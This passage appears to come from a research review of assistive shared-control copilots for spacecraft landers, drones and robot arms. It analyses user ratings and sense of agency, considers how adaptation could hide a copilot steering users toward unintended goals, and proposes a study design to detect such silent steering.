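Schaff and Walter asked participants how far they agreed, on a five-point scale, that each of the two copilots was helpful, responsive and trustworthy, collaborated well and performed consistently. Participants, who knew the copilots only as A and B, also compared them, for example by saying which they preferred. Yoneda and colleagues used the same five qualities and scale.

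McMahan and colleagues asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how easy the landing was, how in control they felt, and how much they believed their inputs affected the rocketship's trajectory. They used the last rating to measure autonomy, because a novice may not feel in control even when flying alone. Jonnavittula and colleagues had people rate on seven-point scales whether the robot recognized the task, helped with it and returned control.

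| Trial | People | Rated above no assistance | Not rated above no assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schaff and Walter, lander, both tasks | 16 | All five qualities | None |
| Schaff and Walter, drone | 16 | Helpful, trustworthy, collaborative | Responsive, consistent (no significant difference reported) |
| Yoneda and colleagues, spacecraft games | 17 | All five qualities | None |
| Yoneda and colleagues, robot arm | 14 | Helpful, consistent, collaborative, trustworthy | Responsive |
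| McMahan and colleagues, IDA | 8 | Ease | Autonomy (about equal) |
| Jonnavittula and colleagues, SARI on kitchen tasks | 10 | Recognized the task, helped with it | Returned control |

Outside the spacecraft games, the copilots did worst on ratings that depend on whether the machine obeyed.

### When better results raise every rating

In the landing trial, participants rated Schaff and Walter's copilot more consistent (p = 0.006) and more responsive (p = 0.00007) than the placebo, which passed on every command unchanged. No copilot can follow a joystick more faithfully than that, so participants must have been rating something other than fidelity to the joystick. Schaff and Walter suggest that participants were unfamiliar with how the craft moves. The same push affects a level craft and a tumbling one differently, and a novice might blame the copilot for the difference.

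The differences were far larger for helpfulness (p = 2 × 10⁻²³), trust and collaboration. With 16 people, a p-value this small means that participants largely agreed and rated the two copilots very differently. The outcome of the flights probably influenced the answers too, because people who crash far less often with one copilot are likely to favor it on any positive statement.

A single rating for a whole set of flights can also hide occasional steering toward the wrong goal. Suppose a copilot turns 15 crashes into 13 good landings and 2 landings at a site the pilot did not want. The pilot could reasonably rate it helpful and trustworthy, and the ratings would not show the two wrong landings.

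People who could already do the task gave more mixed answers. In the robot-arm trial, where participants succeeded in 89 percent of attempts alone, the copilot scored higher than no assistance on every quality except responsiveness. Yoneda and colleagues believe that strong corrections of unreasonable inputs, such as movements away from both posts, made people feel that the system "disrespected" their actions. These participants knew how the arm should respond to the joystick, so they could probably tell a correction from their own mistake. They still rated the copilot more trustworthy, perhaps because its corrections led to the right post.

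The drone trial produced a similar result. Participants commonly observed that the copilot often overrode their commands, but they still favored it on all five comparative statements, with average scores of 4 or more. People can therefore notice an override without objecting to it. Neither trial tested whether they would object if an override took them to the wrong place.

### Ratings of selective help and returned control

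Participants in McMahan and colleagues' trial rated IDA, which intervenes selectively, above the always-on copilot for ease, control and autonomy (p < 0.01). They rated their autonomy with IDA about the same as when flying alone, so the claim in the paper's abstract that people reported greater autonomy with IDA is true only in comparison with the always-on copilot.

IDA executes the pilot's own command whenever it does not intervene, so a high autonomy rating may be accurate. Researchers could check by comparing each person's rating with the share of commands that the system replaced, which McMahan and colleagues did not report. The always-on copilot's low ratings are also hard to interpret. People may have disliked its constant corrections, the timeouts or the landings outside the flags, and the answers to the three questions don't show which.

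SARI's ratings offer better evidence about new tasks. In the study with the drawer and the cup, participants rated SARI favorably overall, but they filled in the survey only once, after doing both known and new tasks, so their scores cannot be separated by task type.

In the kitchen study, participants rated each method after each task. SARI scored highest for recognizing and helping with the task. Unassisted operation scored highest for returning control, followed by SARI and then CASA. The paper doesn't state which tasks went into each score, but the sizes of the statistical tests suggest that recognition and help were scored on the three known tasks and returning control on the two new ones. The tests for recognition and help used 180 scores, which fits ten people rating three methods on three tasks with two statements each. The test for returning control used 120, which fits two tasks.

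If that reading is right, participants noticed that CASA kept pulling toward a known task while they attempted a new one. This is the strongest evidence that users sometimes notice steering. However, CASA's share of control was close to its maximum of 60 percent throughout, and people might miss a weaker or briefer pull. Jonnavittula and colleagues also describe the scale for returning control as a measure of how trustworthy the robot seemed, so a low score could reflect general frustration.

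### Sense of agency and actual control

In cognitive science, sense of agency is the experience of controlling events through one's own actions. According to the comparator model, it falls when people notice a mismatch between the result they expected and the result they observe. Researchers can measure it by asking people directly or by using intentional binding, an effect in which people judge the delay between an action and its result to be shorter when they caused the result themselves.

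In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) tested how assistance affects users' sense of agency. Twenty-four people used a joystick to guide a robot arm to a small can. The arm's direction was a weighted average of the person's command and the copilot's, with the copilot's weight α ranging from 0 to 1. The joystick set the speed, so even at α = 1 the arm moved only while the person pushed.

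Each participant made five pairs of attempts without knowing the settings. After each pair, they said which attempt had more assistance, or that the two were equal. They also rated the later attempt on four statements, such as whether the arm seemed to obey their will and whether they felt they caused its movement.

Ratings on all four statements fell as α rose. Higher agency was correlated with longer, less efficient paths (0.52 across 120 attempts). By contrast, people in the lander trials by Schaff and Walter and by Yoneda and colleagues performed better with a copilot and rated it more responsive than no assistance, although neither trial asked how in control they felt. One likely reason for the difference is that a copilot gives control over the outcome to a novice who cannot keep a spacecraft upright alone. Someone who can already guide an arm to a can gains only a shorter path and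 gives up some say over the movement.

Perceived control matched actual control only roughly. Most participants could distinguish settings 0.2 apart, but most could not distinguish settings 0.1 apart. On average they judged three of the five pairs correctly, compared with one or two by guessing. Some also rated their agency above neutral at high α. The arm moved when they pushed and went where they wanted, so they had little reason to notice that the copilot was choosing the direction.

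The copilot always had the correct goal, so the study doesn't show how people respond to being steered toward a wrong one. Its detection threshold may not apply in that case either. If the copilot's command is as fast as the person's and points 20 degrees away from it, raising α from 0.4 to 0.5 turns the arm by only 2 more degrees. If the two commands are 90 degrees apart, the same change turns the arm by about 11 more degrees, which should be easier to notice.

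Collier and colleagues propose using the angle between the person's command and the executed one to continuously estimate one part of the sense of agency. Ratings tended to be below neutral when the angle was larger. A system could monitor this angle without knowing the user's goal, but the angle alone would not distinguish a 30-degree correction of a slip from a 30-degree push toward the wrong object.

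Collier and colleagues cite several studies in which automation increased users' sense of agency. In one of these, from 2017, Inoue, Takeda and Kimura found that people credited themselves with improvements that came from assistance, even when they knew they were being assisted. This mistake is mostly harmless when the pilot has a goal the copilot was trained on, but it could also lead pilots to blame themselves when a copilot takes them somewhere they didn't intend.

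Users' sense of agency may also depend on who decides what the machine does. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) reports a survey of 21 people about robots for household tasks. People's sense of agency fell more when a third party programmed or operated the robot than when the robot acted autonomously. They cared more about keeping their agency when a task seemed riskier. The survey did not involve shared control, but its findings may be relevant because most copilots learn from goals and demonstrations that someone other than the user chose.

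### How adaptation can hide steering

People change how they use an assistant as they learn what it does. One participant in the first SARI study said that by the end they had stopped helping and the robot still moved correctly. Jonnavittula and colleagues list as a limitation that their method does not model users who change their strategy.

In another part of Collier and colleagues' study, participants could change α with a dial at any time, but they left it unchanged in two thirds of 192 attempts. In 54 percent of attempts, the average α stayed at or near the starting value of 0.5. The researchers suspect that the starting value influenced people and that the dial took too much attention. Participants also had little reason to turn the copilot down, since it always had the right goal. Still, designers should not assume that users will reduce assistance as soon as it gets in their way.

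A user who fights the correction can keep the success rate high, but may have to push harder or aim to one side of the target, which takes more time and effort. Jonnavittula and colleagues measured opposition as the share of time in which the robot's action pointed more than 90 degrees away from the user's. This measure misses a good deal of steering. If the two actions are equally fast and 80 degrees apart, and the robot has 60 percent of the control, the arm moves about 50 degrees away from the user's command, yet none of that time counts as opposition.

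Practice makes this harder to see because participants in the spacecraft trials by Schaff and Walter and by Yoneda and colleagues used the copilot before the test, and some may have already learned to compensate.

Pilots can also give up on a goal, which counts as a failure in a trial with assigned goals but goes unrecorded at home. Suppose a user makes 80 familiar attempts a month with 95 percent success and 20 unfamiliar ones with 25 percent success, for an overall rate of 81 percent. If the user later makes 96 familiar attempts and 4 unfamiliar ones, the overall rate rises to 92 percent even though the copilot has not improved.

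Ratings could rise for the same reason. Under the comparator model, a user who has come to expect the arm to go to the cup feels no mismatch when it does. A system that learns from use may then record the movement as another example of reaching for the cup, which would strengthen its pull toward the cup.

### A study that could detect silent steering

A direct test would ask people about their goal while they are pursuing it. Suppose a copilot has learned to reach for two cups, and a plate on the same table is the held-out goal. Researchers would recruit people who can reach all three objects unaided, so that they could not mistake the copilot's steering for their own lack of skill. Before each attempt, participants would record their goal where the copilot cannot access it. They would use the copilot in some attempts and a placebo in others, in random order and without knowing which one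 they were using.

At a random moment in half of the attempts, the researchers would pause the arm and ask, "What are you trying to reach now?" and "Where is the arm heading?" They would then copy the arm's position into a simulation and run the copilot many times without further commands, to see where it usually goes. For a participant who originally chose the plate, the answers could distinguish four cases:

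| Goal the participant gives | Where they think the arm is heading | Where the copilot takes it | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate | Plate | Plate | The help carries over |
| Plate | Plate | Cup | Silent steering |
| Plate | Cup | Cup | Steering the participant has noticed |
| Cup | Cup | Cup | The participant has changed goals |

The questions might make people more alert, so half of the attempts would have no pause. If the arm reached the plate more often in the attempts with a pause, the questions had probably prompted people to resist.

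To test whether participants had learned to compensate for the copilot, the researchers could switch it off without warning. A participant used to pushing against a leftward pull would at first drift right. In a final stage, participants would choose their own goals for the same reward. If they chose the plate less often with the copilot than with the placebo, the copilot would be changing what people attempt, which success rates don't measure.

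If 20 participants each made 10 paused attempts to reach the plate with the copilot, a silent-steering rate of 10 percent would produce about 20 cases. The margin of error would be at least 4 percentage points either way, and probably more, because attempts by the same person tend to be alike.
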